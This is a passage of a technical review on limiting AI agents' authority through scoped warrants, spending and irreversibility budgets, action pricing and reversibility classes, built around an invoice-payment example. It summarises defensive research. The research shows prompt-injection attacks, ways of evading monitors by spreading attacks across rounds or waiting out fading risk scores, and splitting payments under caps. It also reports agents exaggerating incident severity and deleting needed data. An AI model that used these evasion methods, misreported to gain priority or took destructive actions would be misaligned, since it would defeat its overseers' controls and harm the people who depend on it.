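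PAuth controls the values in a call, while the permissions in these CAPMAS tests covered whole tools. For the invoice job, a permission for `pay_invoice` would not restrict the supplier or the amount. Veski and colleagues give a similar example, in which a user asks for the average salary of one project's developers. The personnel system has no function for averages, so the agent needs permission to read individual employees' records. CAPMAS stores the original question in the token, and a language model compares it with the agent's final action. This check might catch an agent looking up the chief executive's salary, but Veski and colleagues describe it as a heuristic defence, so it offers less certainty than a fixed limit.

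### The ambiguity objection

Sharma and colleagues answer the objection that natural language is too ambiguous to yield precise permissions by separating ambiguity from excess authority. "Transfer exactly $100 to Bob" is clear, yet under OAuth the agent typically receives permission to make transfers in general, and clearer wording would not change that. For unclear requests, they suggest that the agent restate the task and the user confirm it before work begins. The rest of their design assumes unambiguous tasks.

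The PAuth paper is right that broad permissions are a problem even when the request is clear, but its reply doesn't establish how often real requests are clear enough for PAuth to work smoothly. With the benchmark's original wording, 29 of the 100 tasks led to a question for the user. One task, for example, was to update a rent payment, but the request didn't state the new rent.

A phrase with two reasonable meanings is more dangerous than a missing amount, which PAuth can detect and prompt for. If a principal writes "pay this month's invoices", the server's model has to interpret that as invoices dated this month or due this month. If it chooses the wrong meaning and the agent makes the same choice, the payments match the slice and no prompt appears.

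Sharma and colleagues argue that translation errors will nearly always cause extra questions rather than harmful calls, because a harmful call would get through only if its values happened to match the wrong program. This is convincing for random errors, but much less so when the agent and the server misread the task in the same way. The user could catch a shared misreading when asked to confirm the restated task, provided they read it carefully, and PAuth's security depends on their doing so.

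### One warrant for twelve payments, or twelve warrants

Warrant W1 covers the whole invoice job and checks the invoice, supplier and amount separately, so it would allow the agent to pay 4,000 dollars for the 1,150-dollar invoice INV-07 and send the money to the wrong approved supplier. Even if the agent paid each invoice only once, it could spend 48,000 dollars (12 × 4,000) on a job worth 18,400 dollars.

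The agent could also pay an invoice twice. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) observed a duplicate of a legitimate payment in a pilot test. The credential limited the agent's actions and resources, but not how often it could use them.

The company could instead issue 12 single-use warrants, each naming one invoice, its supplier and the exact amount. The agent could then spend at most 18,400 dollars, and it could not pay an invoice twice under the same warrant. But the company must know all 12 invoices before it issues the warrants. If a supplier then corrects a bill, or a thirteenth invoice arrives, the agent has to stop and request another warrant. Enforcement points also have to keep a shared record of which warrants the agent has used.

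Single-use warrants don't prevent duplicate actions if the issuer keeps no record of what it has already approved. An agent that asks again to pay invoice INV-07 could receive a second valid warrant. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) tested this with 4,036 repeated requests. Systems that tracked only each token's identifier blocked reuse of the old token but allowed a new one for the same action. The systems that prevented duplicates tied every token to a lasting record of the original approval.

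AP2 offers something between one broad warrant and 12 exact ones. As *ActWithin* (2026) describes it, the user first approves an open mandate with general constraints, which can include limits on total spending and the number of payments. The agent later signs a closed mandate that fixes the payee and amount of a particular payment. A similar arrangement for the invoice job could specify five suppliers, 12 payments and 18,400 dollars before all the invoices had arrived. It would still need a record of paid invoices, because otherwise an agent could pay INV-07 twice, leave INV-12 unpaid and stay within the 12 payments.

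### Separating a bad decision from its effect

A narrow scope can stop a harmful call from running, though it doesn't stop a model from choosing one. Hagverdiyev designed an experiment to measure this blocking effect alone. Five small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, worked through 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments. In each, the model read material containing a planted instruction and then chose its next action.

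Hagverdiyev recorded the call the model chose, then submitted that same call under four kinds of credential, restoring the service to the same starting state each time. This method, called paired replay, keeps chance differences in the model's behaviour out of the comparison. If the model chose again for each credential, it might attempt a deletion under one and a harmless read under another.

| Credential | What the service checks | Harmful calls that ran | Safe next step after a refusal |
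|---|---|---|---|
| Broad bearer token | Signature, intended service, task and expiry | 1,649 | – |
| Scoped token | The above, plus the action and resource | 0 | 1,766 of 2,054 |
| Scoped token with DPoP | The above, plus proof that the sender has a private key | 0 | 1,760 of 2,054 |
| Open Policy Agent | Action and resource, using a separate policy program | 0 | 1,773 of 2,054 |

The models chose 2,054 calls outside their tasks. The broad token let 1,649 of them run, and the others failed for reasons unrelated to the token. The rate of harmful execution under the broad token ranged from 8.9% of valid decisions for Qwen3 4B to 37.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.

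Hagverdiyev counted a call as harmful only if it ran and fell outside the permissions written by hand for the task, so any working check of those permissions would produce these zeros. The harm the models would have caused without the check is more informative. The scoped credentials blocked none of the 2,463 permitted tool calls the models made after reading the planted text. DPoP and Open Policy Agent prevented no additional harm here, but the main experiment didn't include the stolen tokens that DPoP is designed to guard against.

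The table's last column reports "safe next steps" rather than completed tasks. A model earned one by making a permitted call or by calling no tool at all, and nobody checked its final answer. A smaller test, using Llama 3.2 3B on six AgentDojo tasks, did score completion. In 24 attacked runs with the broad token, AgentDojo's scorer recorded 11 successful attacks and five completed tasks. With the scoped token, it recorded no successful attacks and six completed tasks. Without an attack, the model completed its task in nine of 24 runs with either token. The narrower scope didn't visibly reduce completion, but the test is poorly suited to detecting a small reduction because the model failed most of its tasks even without an attack.

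### Harm through permitted calls

A permitted call can still contain a false statement. In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) gave two agents a security incident each and made them compete for the same escalation slot. Both had permission to change any incident in the queue. With no check on which agent owned an incident, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered with the other agent's incident in 27 of 40 runs, and the other agent missed an avoidable deadline in 15 runs. A rule that confined each agent to its own incident reduced both numbers to zero.

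Some agents in the protected runs still exaggerated the severity of their own incident to move ahead. In one run, where a second model rather than a fixed rule judged each call, the exaggeration made the other agent miss its deadline. Neither defence could block the false report, because each agent had authority to set its own incident's severity. A warrant could cap the severity, but the issuer would need to know the correct level without relying on the agent.

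Confidential information can also leave through a permitted call. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a large class of checks can't prevent this. Their Proposition 1 rests on three premises:

- The check considers who is acting, the purpose, the operation, the data's labels, the destination and the chain of grants, but not what a message contains or how long it is.
- An active grant authorises the destination, so the check accepts at least one harmless message sent there.
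- Outsiders can read what arrives at that destination.

If a secret replaces the harmless message and everything else stays the same, the check receives the same information as before. It must therefore allow this message too, and the outsiders can then read the secret.

The first premise depends on how the secret is labeled. If trusted software labels it and the grant doesn't include that label, the check has different information and can refuse. The proof therefore applies when the task already authorizes the agent to send data with that label, or when the agent can omit the label.

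The invoice job meets all three premises. W1 lets the agent email five suppliers and accepts any value for `body`. An instruction planted in one supplier's invoice could tell the agent to send that supplier its competitors' prices. That supplier is on the list, so the email would pass every check.

Tran-Truong and colleagues saw the same pattern in a test with Qwen2.5-7B on five kinds of office work. DelegateGuard reduced the number of attacked runs that leaked data from 38 of 45 to nine, and the agents using it completed all 45 runs that had no attack. All nine leaks occurred in code review, where the agent handled details of an undisclosed vulnerability and its job was to post comments that outsiders could read.

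The evaluation of DelegateGuard also included 26 attacks, most of which stayed within the agent's granted authority. DelegateGuard let three through, all in code review, and a simple list of allowed destinations also let three through. In ten further cases, an agent tried to act after the task had ended or to send the wrong data to an allowed destination. DelegateGuard refused all ten, while the list refused none.

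A monitor that searched outgoing messages for the secret stopped all 26 attacks, but it also blocked four of five legitimate messages. When Tran-Truong and colleagues used this monitor across whole workflows, agents completed only 20% of ordinary tasks. They therefore recommend adding content checks for destinations that outsiders can read, rather than replacing the grant with a monitor. They also recommend declassification, an explicit decision by a trusted party that particular information may leave. A person or a company rule should approve any new external destination before it enters a grant, and by default, data without a label should not leave.

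The company could apply a simple content check to W1 by replacing "any value" for `body` with a list of 12 exact payment notices, one for each invoice. The agent could still send a notice to the wrong supplier or send one twice, but it could no longer write a competitor's prices into the email.

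## Budgets on what an agent may do without a person

Warrant W1 applies the same conditions to every payment the agent makes. An autonomy budget adds a running total, so the enforcement point can allow the first payment and refuse the fiftieth.

### What a budget can count

Writers use "autonomy budget" and similar terms for at least six quantities. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) proposes a budget for software agents that combines money and computing, the risk of failure, and the human attention that reviews and approvals take up. The paper includes no measurements of its own. Amazon Web Services' guidance, *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs*, is mostly about running costs. It recommends separate limits for each cycle of the agent's loop, each task and each day, plus a cap on tool calls.

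| Quantity | A possible cap for the invoice job | What can still go wrong under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 12 payments | Each payment could be for 4,000 dollars |
| Money | 18,400 dollars paid out | A duplicate uses money meant for another invoice |
| Time | One hour | A fast agent can make many payments in an hour |
| Expected loss | 500 dollars of estimated loss | The estimate may be too low |
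| Irreversible effect | A total score of 3.0 | The scores may treat very different actions as equal |
| Human attention | Two approval requests | A third request that deserves attention has to wait |

A spending cap can limit what an agent pays out or what it costs to run, but capping one does little to limit the other. The invoice agent might use less than a dollar of computing to pay out 48,000 dollars. A loop of retries at a few cents each can also add thousands of dollars in running costs before anyone notices. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed incidents from 21 agent frameworks in which an agent overran its budget. The incidents come from public reports on GitHub, so they show that the problem recurs but not how common it is.

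The cap on human attention limits how often the agent may ask for help, while the other five caps limit what it may do before it has to ask.

### How permitted calls add up to harm

Calls that are each permitted can still do harm when they are repeated or combined. An agent that is supposed to make 12 payments would cause a serious loss by making 50. An agent might also read a confidential file, summarise it, put the summary in an archive, create a link to the archive and email the link. Each step could be routine office work, but together they leak the file's contents. A budget is good at stopping repetition, but it would probably miss this leak because it takes only five calls. A rule such as AgentCap's ban on holding certain permissions together suits that case better.

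Repetition is harder to notice when the calls come from many agents. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulated a company with 50 purchasing agents, each allowed orders of up to 50,000 dollars, and a company-wide limit of 250,000 dollars of unrecoverable exposure per trading day. A sudden rise in a supplier's prices then made every agent likely to buy at once. Checks on individual agents approved every purchase, yet the total exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times the limit. With ten agents the total stayed within the limit, and with 1,000 it reached 48 times the limit. These multiples depend on the simulation's settings, since it generated purchases at random and used no language models, but under any settings a check without access to the total can't block the purchase that exceeds the limit.

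The calls can also be spread over time. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Does Not Compose*, study agents that run unattended for many rounds and pick up new work in each. Common safeguards begin every round with a clean record. Suppose a safeguard stops an attack 95% of the time and the rounds are independent. The chance that at least one attack succeeds in *N* rounds is then

1 − 0.95^*N*,

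which passes one half at 14 rounds. Wu and colleagues caution that real rounds are often not independent, because a fixed rule blocks the same attack every time. In one of their tests, attack success against an ordinary safeguard rose from 2.9% over five rounds to 6.2% over ten, then stayed at 6.2% over 20.

Their central result doesn't assume independence. Suppose an attacker spreads an attack over several rounds so that everything the monitor sees over the whole run is statistically identical to what it would see in a harmless one. The monitor must then raise the alarm equally often in both cases, however capable it is. To catch 95% of these attacks, it would have to stop 95% of harmless runs as well. A monitor with extra evidence, such as a record that someone already rejected the same piece of work, could tell the two apart perfectly.

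This follows almost directly from the assumption, which is a strong one. A real attack may well leave some trace within a round, especially if the agent recalls the earlier pieces from memory. In practice, some records have to be kept after the round ends, and they must contain information that the monitor's ordinary inputs lack.

Wu and colleagues show that if a risk score carries over from round to round but fades, an attacker can wait until it is low enough to get through. In their test, a suspicious event set the score to 0.8, the score lost 30% of its value each round, and the system blocked a risky task while the score was at least 0.5. After one quiet round the score was 0.56, and the system blocked every attack. After two quiet rounds it was 0.39, and 97.0% of attacks succeeded. When the score never faded, no attack succeeded after one, two or four quiet rounds.

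Their own system, LoopHarness, keeps its records for the whole session. If an event breaks one of its fixed rules, the risk score stops fading. LoopHarness also counts irreversible actions that its rules identify as unauthorised or that come with evidence of an attack, and it halts the agent when the count reaches a budget *B*. If at most *m* irreversible actions can run between two checks, the number of actions that break its authorisation rules can never exceed

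*B* + *m* − 1.

The count is at most *B* − 1 at the last check the agent passes, and at most *m* more actions can follow before the next check, so the total is at most *B* − 1 + *m*. With a budget of 3 and two actions between checks, the maximum is four, whether the agent runs for ten rounds or 10,000. This bound does not depend on any model's judgement. But LoopHarness relies on a second model to detect harmful actions that satisfy every written rule, and Wu and colleagues can bound only the expected number of these actions.

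Wu and colleagues tested LoopHarness on 200 tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, a collection of simulated agent tasks, in runs of ten tasks each. They used five kinds of attack, for a total of 1,000 attacked runs per system. The attacks succeeded in 88.4% to 97.6% of runs against the comparison systems and in 0.1% against LoopHarness. Without an attack, LoopHarness still completed 96.9% of the targeted tasks. The rates for the comparison systems are high partly because each attack was built to exploit those systems' lack of a particular record. The main test used one set of models and one random seed.

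One of the five attacks resubmitted work that the agent had already finished. It succeeded in 97.0% of runs without the component that limits how often each item may be completed, and in 0.5% with it. This limit fits the invoice job better than a general cap on payments would.

### The irreversibility budget

Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes a budget for military AI agents that counts how much they do that nobody can undo. Each tool call *a* has an irreversibility score ι(*a*) between 0 and 1. A read-only database query scores 0, and transmitting an authorisation to release a weapon scores 1. (How to rate the actions in between is a problem of its own.) The total after *t* calls is

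*I*(*t*) = ι(*a*₁) + ι(*a*₂) + … + ι(*a*ₜ),

and the agent pauses for a person's authorisation when *I*(*t*) reaches or exceeds the budget. A commander sets the budget for each mission and decides whether to replenish it. The agent must also present its planned calls with a forecast of how much of the budget they will use.

Sahoo illustrates the idea with a written scenario and reports no experiments. Eight surveillance drones have individual budgets of 5.0 each and a shared budget of 25.0. The individual budgets add up to 40.0, so if the drones spend at the same rate, the shared cap stops them when each has used 3.125. A single busy drone could reach its own limit of 5.0 first.

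For the invoice job, suppose the company scores each payment 0.25 and every other call 0, and sets the budget at 3.0. The total reaches 3.0 with the twelfth payment, so the agent pauses exactly when the job should be finished.

The pause rule detects an overrun only after the payment that caused it. With a budget of 3.1, for example, the total after 12 payments is 3.0, so a thirteenth payment goes through and takes the total to 3.25. Reserving the score before the call runs prevents this. The enforcement point adds 0.25 to the current 3.0 and refuses the thirteenth payment because 3.25 is more than 3.1.

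Neither version prevents an early duplicate payment, so the job still needs a record of paid invoices. If the agent pays INV-07 twice in a row, the second payment takes the total from 1.75 to 2.0 and looks like any other. The budget limits the job to 12 payments in all, but 1,150 dollars has still gone out by mistake.

### Reserving before acting

When several agents share a budget, they can exceed it if checking the total and updating it are separate steps. Suppose the total is 2.75 out of 3.1 and two sub-agents each want to make a payment that would add 0.25. Both read 2.75, calculate that the payment would fit, and pay, which brings the total to 3.25. The enforcement point has to check the total and reserve the amount in one indivisible step, so that the second check includes the first reservation.

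Khan tested this with parallel sub-agents that shared a spending cap. When each checked the balance without a lock, they overspent in all 30 trials. Three more careful designs, including an ordinary Python counter with a lock, never overspent in 30 trials each. Khan's own design uses the programming language Rust, whose compiler rejects programs that mistakenly copy a budget or reuse it after handing it to a sub-agent. For a single agent, a four-line Python counter worked just as well.

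The technique is much older than language models. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) traces it to the escrow method that O'Neil described in 1986 for transactions that draw on a limited quantity. The paper adds that the service carrying out an instruction must never charge more than the limit stated in it, a condition the agent's operator can't enforce alone. For example, if a bank could add a fee to a payment, a reservation for the invoice amount would be too small.

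Model providers sometimes break this condition. Some models reason at length before they answer, and Khan notes that providers bill for this hidden reasoning even though the usual output limit does not cover it. For these models, he treats his budget as a backup to the provider's own controls.

Reserving also ties up money, because the software has to reserve enough for the most expensive plausible outcome. Khan's default method reserved four to six times the actual cost of calls. A method that learned from earlier calls reduced the median to 2.11 times. Counting tokens exactly removed nearly all of the excess but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each reservation. Over-reserving is a minor concern for the invoice job, because the amount of each payment is known before the call runs.

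### Sub-agents, retries and resets

If the invoice agent hands the ten smaller invoices to a sub-agent, it can give the sub-agent 2.5 of the 3.0 and keep 0.5 for the two larger ones. In general, an agent's own spending plus the budgets it gives away must not exceed the budget it received. *Agent Contracts* (2026) applied this rule to a team of three research agents on 50 topics and found no violations. In one trial, however, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the system stopped it. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) explains that the monitor checks between actions, so a single call can exceed the budget before anyone knows how much it used. An agent can therefore overspend even when the budgets were divided correctly.

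Separate shares can also leave part of the budget idle. If a supplier withdraws one of the smaller invoices, the sub-agent is left with 0.25 that the main agent can't use until the sub-agent returns it. Sahoo's overlapping caps avoid this because any drone may draw on the common 25.0, but every action then needs an up-to-date shared total. That suits agents that all pass through one enforcement point, but if the agents run on machines that may lose contact with one another, fixed shares are more suitable.

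Retries need a rule because a failed call may have taken effect. Suppose the bank's reply to the fifth payment never arrives. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, releases a reservation only when it is certain that the operation never started. If the outcome is unclear and there is no better measurement, it counts the full reservation as used. Under that rule, retrying the fifth payment takes another 0.25 from the budget, and the agent will run out before it reaches the last invoice. This is inconvenient, but the alternative is to assume that no money moved. Retries must also draw on the same budget as the first attempt. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that total use then stays within the original budget, however many retries there are.

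A budget that resets too often limits very little. With a budget of 3.0 for each run, an agent restarted five times in a day can make 60 payments. Mohammadi observes that short budget periods limit sudden bursts while long ones limit slow campaigns, so an operator probably needs both. The count also has to survive a crash or a restored backup. When LoopHarness returns the agent's memory to an earlier state, it leaves the counters unchanged.

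### Pricing each action

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) replaces a general score with a price, by analogy with insurance. The price is a cautious estimate of how much more loss an action could cause than a safe substitute fixed in advance. For a large payment, the substitute is a draft for a person to approve. For deleting a database table, it is a log entry that records the proposed deletion. Reads, simple additions and small payments have a price of zero.

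A priced action goes through three steps:

1. **Quote.** The software identifies the action, examines the current state of the system and calculates a price. Nothing changes yet.
2. **Bind.** If the price fits within the remaining budget, the software deducts it and issues a signed token for that one action. If not, it runs the substitute or refers the action to a person.
3. **Commit.** The software confirms that neither the action nor the relevant data has changed since the quote, and then runs the action.

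The deduction is permanent, even if the action turns out to cause no loss. This lets Chen state a guarantee for the whole job. If the price of each action *s* covers its loss with probability at least 1 − α*ₛ*, and these chances of failure add up to no more than α, then total losses stay within total prices with probability at least 1 − α. For a job with 20 priced actions and a 5% overall chance of failure, each price may fall short only 0.25% of the time. Longer jobs therefore need higher prices for each action, and the guarantee depends on how accurate the loss estimates are.

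Chen collected 360 sequences of proposed actions from three models doing database maintenance, then used paired replay to test the same proposals under different budgets.

| Budget | Average loss | Runs with a destructive action |
|---|---|---|
| 5,250 | 0 dollars | 0% |
| 5,750 | 153 dollars | 0% |
| 6,250 | 227 dollars | 0% |
| 6,500 | 947 dollars | 53.3% |
| 8,000 | 948 dollars | 53.3% |

With no budget, the three models caused average losses of 988 to 1,226 dollars. Most of the protection disappears when the budget rises from 6,250 to 6,500, because deleting a table counts as roughly 6,400 against it. The budget works as a ban on deletion until it is large enough to cover one, and then it allows the deletion whether or not it is a good idea.

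In a smaller live test, three models worked on a table that looked unused but was still needed, and on a second task involving old rows. With a budget of 500, the system prevented data loss in all 30 runs. A budget of 6,500 left the outcome to the model's judgement. Two of the models then deleted the table in all five of their runs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 deleted it in two of five.

Prices also create an incentive to split actions. In one of Chen's tests, a 500-dollar refund had a price of 675 and exceeded a budget of 500. Ten 50-dollar coupons gave away the same amount for free, because each was below the limit for small payments. Chen's remedy adds up everything given to one customer within a period and prices the total *E* at

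1.5 × (*E* − 50) for any total above 50 dollars.

The ten coupons then also use 675 of the budget. The software calculates this amount for the whole bundle before the first coupon goes out, since otherwise the agent could issue several before it ran out of budget. Chen has tried this only in a small test with a fixed time period.

Mohammadi found a similar benefit in counting exposure against a budget. When an attacker split a $1.5 million transfer into many small ones, checks on individual calls let the full amount through. A shared budget let through $459,000, no matter how small the individual transfers were.

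### When the budget runs out

An agent that stops abruptly when its budget runs out may leave a job half done. The job is easy to resume if the agent has paid eight of 12 invoices, but may not be if it has finished half of a database migration. Sahoo's requirement that agents forecast their budget use helps, because a person can see before the work starts whether the budget is too small.

AWS recommends slowing an agent down as it nears its daily limit and cutting it off suddenly only when a session is out of control. This makes sense for computing costs. It is less useful for payments, because a slowed agent can still make wrong payments, and slowing it only gives people more time to notice them.

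Repeated failure can be a reason to stop an agent before its budget runs out. In Chen's live test, models made an average of 1.0 to 2.4 further priced proposals after first being refused. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents that manage servers, hands an incident to a person after repeated refusals, repeated failed repairs of the same object, or a change that doesn't improve the problem that prompted it. Anthropic's Claude Code also has a limit on repeated denials.

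A cutoff triggered by observed losses is a poor substitute for a reservation. In Mohammadi's simulation, one such cutoff halted all the agents when observed losses reached the company's limit. Losses ended at 1.03 times the limit when reports were instant, and at 2.2 times the limit when reports arrived 50 time steps late.

If a person lets an agent exceed its budget, Mohammadi recommends recording the approval as a separate exception and leaving the ordinary budget unchanged. Someone reading the records later can then tell the risk a person accepted from the risk the budget allowed by default.

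Attackers can deliberately trigger the stop. Sahoo warns that an attacker could feed agents false data to push them into a restricted mode. Wu and colleagues tested an extreme case in which the attacker's only aim was to trigger LoopHarness's permanent risk flag. The agent did not complete all of its work in any run. LoopHarness has no procedure for clearing the flag, and Wu and colleagues conclude that such a system needs one, with proof of who authorised the clearance and what it covers.

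### The objection that scores and caps are arbitrary

In the invoice job, the score of 0.25 per payment is arbitrary. The company chose that score and a budget of 3.0 because together they allow 12 payments, but a score of 0.125 and a budget of 1.5 would have done the same. Sahoo lists the calibration of such measures among the proposal's main limitations.

Scoring all actions on a common scale is the more serious problem. If a payment scores 0.25 and an entirely irreversible action scores 1, a budget meant to allow 12 invoice payments also allows three entirely irreversible actions, such as permanent deletions of company records. The warrant would block those deletions here, since W1 includes no tool for deleting anything, but an agent with wider permissions would not have that protection. Separate budgets for payments, deletions and messages keep an allowance for payments from also permitting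 deletions. Mohammadi allows for this by letting a charge have several components when money, lost data and legal exposure have no common unit.

Prices in money are less arbitrary, because an operator can compare them with actual losses and correct them. They can still be badly wrong. Mohammadi's budget kept every correctly priced run within the company's limit, but actual losses could exceed that limit when the system misclassified an action or when one event caused many losses at once. The accounting guarantees only that recorded charges stay under the cap. Chen's results suggest that operators can't copy a cap from one job to another. The budget needed to release half of the authority that agents requested ranged from 289 units for customer refunds to 6,457 for database work.

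Operators can test a cap before they rely on it. In Mohammadi's simulation, a budget equal to the company's limit allowed all the routine purchases before the price rise but only 14% of the sudden rush. Larger budgets allowed more of the rush, but the risk of exceeding the limit increased when the budget was more than 1.5 times the limit. A company still has to decide how much risk to accept, but it can estimate how much buying each budget would block and how likely it would be to exceed its limit.

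The objection is weakest against simple counts. If an agent has to pay 12 invoices totaling 18,400 dollars, its budget can be 12 payments and 18,400 dollars. When a job has natural totals like these, they are a better basis for a budget than an abstract score. Scores are more useful for open-ended work, where nobody can list the actions in advance. Even a crude score then puts some limit on what the agent can do before a person looks, provided that the most damaging actions have their own limits.

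## Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

An operator can set separate limits for the most damaging actions only after someone has decided which actions those are. An action class is a category of tool calls that an enforcement point treats alike. Several schemes for agents sort calls into classes by how much of their effect can be undone.

### Undoing an action and making up for it

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, study agents whose users change their minds partway through a job. They divide actions into four classes:

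- Some actions, such as reading a file, change nothing outside the agent, so there is nothing to undo.
- An action *a* is reversible if a second action *a*⁻¹ cancels it exactly, so that doing *a* and then *a*⁻¹ leaves the world as it was. Creating a file is reversible because the agent can delete it.
- An action is compensable if nothing cancels it exactly but a further step reaches an acceptable result. Booking a ticket is compensable if the agent can cancel it for a fee.
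- An action is irreversible if no such step exists or its cost is prohibitive, as when an agent deletes the only copy of some data.

Compensation is an old idea from database design. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) traces it to sagas, which break a long transaction into small ones and give each an operation that undoes its side effects. The designer of a saga knows the steps in advance, while an agent chooses them as it goes. SagaLLM, an earlier system, relies on a language model to find the inputs for each compensating call, but the model may invent them. An invented payment reference could lead an agent to cancel the wrong payment. There is also little research on undoing agents' work. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

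Zhai and colleagues conclude that better planning can't remove the consequences of an action the agent has already taken. If a user's new instruction conflicts with a compensable action, someone has to compensate for it. If it conflicts with an irreversible one, the agent can't fully satisfy the instruction. This follows from the definitions, but it is useful in practice because operators can change the tools or postpone the irreversible steps. The invoice agent could prepare all 12 payments as drafts and release them at the end, which would leave more time to catch a mistake.

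Emails are harder to classify. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which concerns agents that operate a computer through its screen, similarly holds that a cancellation message can offset a mistaken notification. Under other schemes, a sent email is irreversible. A correction is enough if the email gave the wrong meeting time, but it doesn't help if the email contained a competitor's prices.

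### Irreversibility and severity

An action's severity is how much harm it does, and its irreversibility is how much of its effect can't be undone. In 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro wiped a production environment and then recreated it. According to the technology news site The Stack, this caused a 13-hour outage of a cost-reporting service in China. Recreating the environment could not undo the outage for customers. Amazon blamed user error and overly broad permissions.

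A thank-you email to a supplier is the opposite case, since nobody can unsend it but it harms no one. A rule based on irreversibility alone would hold the email and could let the outage happen, so an operator also has to consider severity.

### Conditions for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring things exactly:

1. A version history or saved copy contains the full earlier state.
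2. The party undoing the change already has the authority to write that state back, without another person's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log, for example, may contain the full earlier state but provide no way to restore it. Waghmare and Sufi use these conditions to define five classes, each with a suggested policy.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
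|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside changed | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the earlier state, with all three conditions met | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a limited and knowable cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time |
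| R4, irreversible | No recovery or compensation is possible | Never act without explicit authorisation |

R3 also includes any change to access rights, credentials or the availability of a service. A call with several effects goes into the highest class that applies, and an unknown tool goes into R4.

An operator can move some calls to a lower class by first saving the state that the call would change. The software must confirm that the copy exists before the call runs, or the call keeps its original class. A saved copy can't lower the class of a disclosure, because people who have seen the information still know it after the file is restored.

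### Four hard cases

Posting a public message is R4 even if the service has a delete button, because people may read or copy the message before it is deleted. Calls that send notifications as a side effect are harder to classify. If closing a support ticket automatically emails everyone following it, Waghmare and Sufi ignore the email and classify the call by whether someone can reopen the ticket. They acknowledge that another reviewer might count the email and choose a higher class.

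A refund function doesn't by itself make a payment compensable, because R2 requires a known cost and an outcome the principal accepts. Suppose the invoice agent pays INV-07 to the wrong approved supplier. If the bank lets the company cancel the payment for a fixed fee, R2 fits. If the supplier has to agree to return the money, recovery depends on an outsider and R3 fits better. The same `pay_invoice` call could move from R2 to R3 within hours, when the bank's cancellation period ends.

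The third case is a file that a colleague has edited since the agent changed it. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways to undo the agent's edit, using four versions of a text file. The first restored the whole saved copy, and the second did so only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The third used a three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file to separate the agent's changes from everyone else's.

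| Colleague's later edit | Restore the whole copy | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original returns | Original returns | Original returns |
| In another paragraph | Colleague's work is lost | File stays as it is | Only the agent's edit goes |
| On the same line | Colleague's work is lost | File stays as it is | File stays as it is |

The results were the same for all four files. Leaving the file alone protects the colleague's work, but the agent's mistake remains until a person corrects it.

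A database query that begins with `SELECT` normally only reads data, but it can also call a function that deletes rows. A rule that put every `SELECT` in R0 would let the deletion run unchecked. Waghmare and Sufi recommend lowering a call's class only when the call matches a narrow form known to be safe, because a search for alarming words will miss some dangerous calls.

### Undo commands that restore too little or too much

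Waghmare and Sufi also tested undo commands in Git, the system most programmers use to track versions of code, and in the database program SQLite. After an ordinary Git commit, which records a set of changes, the usual undo command restored everything they measured. When the agent committed while merging two versions, the command restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was in progress. When a colleague committed after the agent, undoing the latest commit removed the colleague's commit and left the agent's in place.

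In SQLite, an agent can undo creating a table by deleting it. If someone has added a row in the meantime, the deletion destroys that row too. The database then looks exactly as it did before the agent acted, so a check that compares it with the original would report a perfect recovery.

Whether closing a browser tab lost unsaved text depended on the page and the browser. Reopening the tab restored text in a plain text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. In all three browsers, text in a rich-text editor was lost, but pages that saved every keystroke locally restored it. The setups differed in other ways, so the browser may not be the only cause. Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular claims, and the results don't show how often recovery fails in ordinary use.

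### Who labels the tools, and how well the labels agree

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Their registry lists 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) already lets developers describe a tool's risks with four yes-or-no hints: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches the outside world (Model Context Protocol, 2026). By default, software assumes that a tool without hints makes destructive changes and reaches the outside world. Software must treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, since a malicious developer could label a deletion tool as read-only.

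Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into their own classes and could compare the results for 481 tools. The labels differed for 118 of them, or 24.5%. Some differences were unavoidable, because no combination of hints translates into R2. The more important differences concerned 61 tools, of which 41 needed approval only under the hints and 20 only under the registry. Ten of those 20 were irreversible according to the registry but read-only according to the hints.

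The registry may be wrong in some of these cases, since it is a draft prepared with AI assistance. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148. Of those ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower. Sufi made 139 of the ratings by approving an AI system's suggestions in batches, so the review is weak evidence about which label is right.

Most of the disagreements were in the three middle classes. Ratings matched for 58 of the 68 tools that the registry had put in R0 or R4, but for only 17 of the 80 rated tools in the classes between. R1 is the only class in which an agent may make changes without asking, and just one of its 31 tools kept that label. The ends of the scale seem fairly easy to recognise, but an operator should test a tool's recovery before relying on an R1 label to let an agent use it.

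### Replaying recorded attacks

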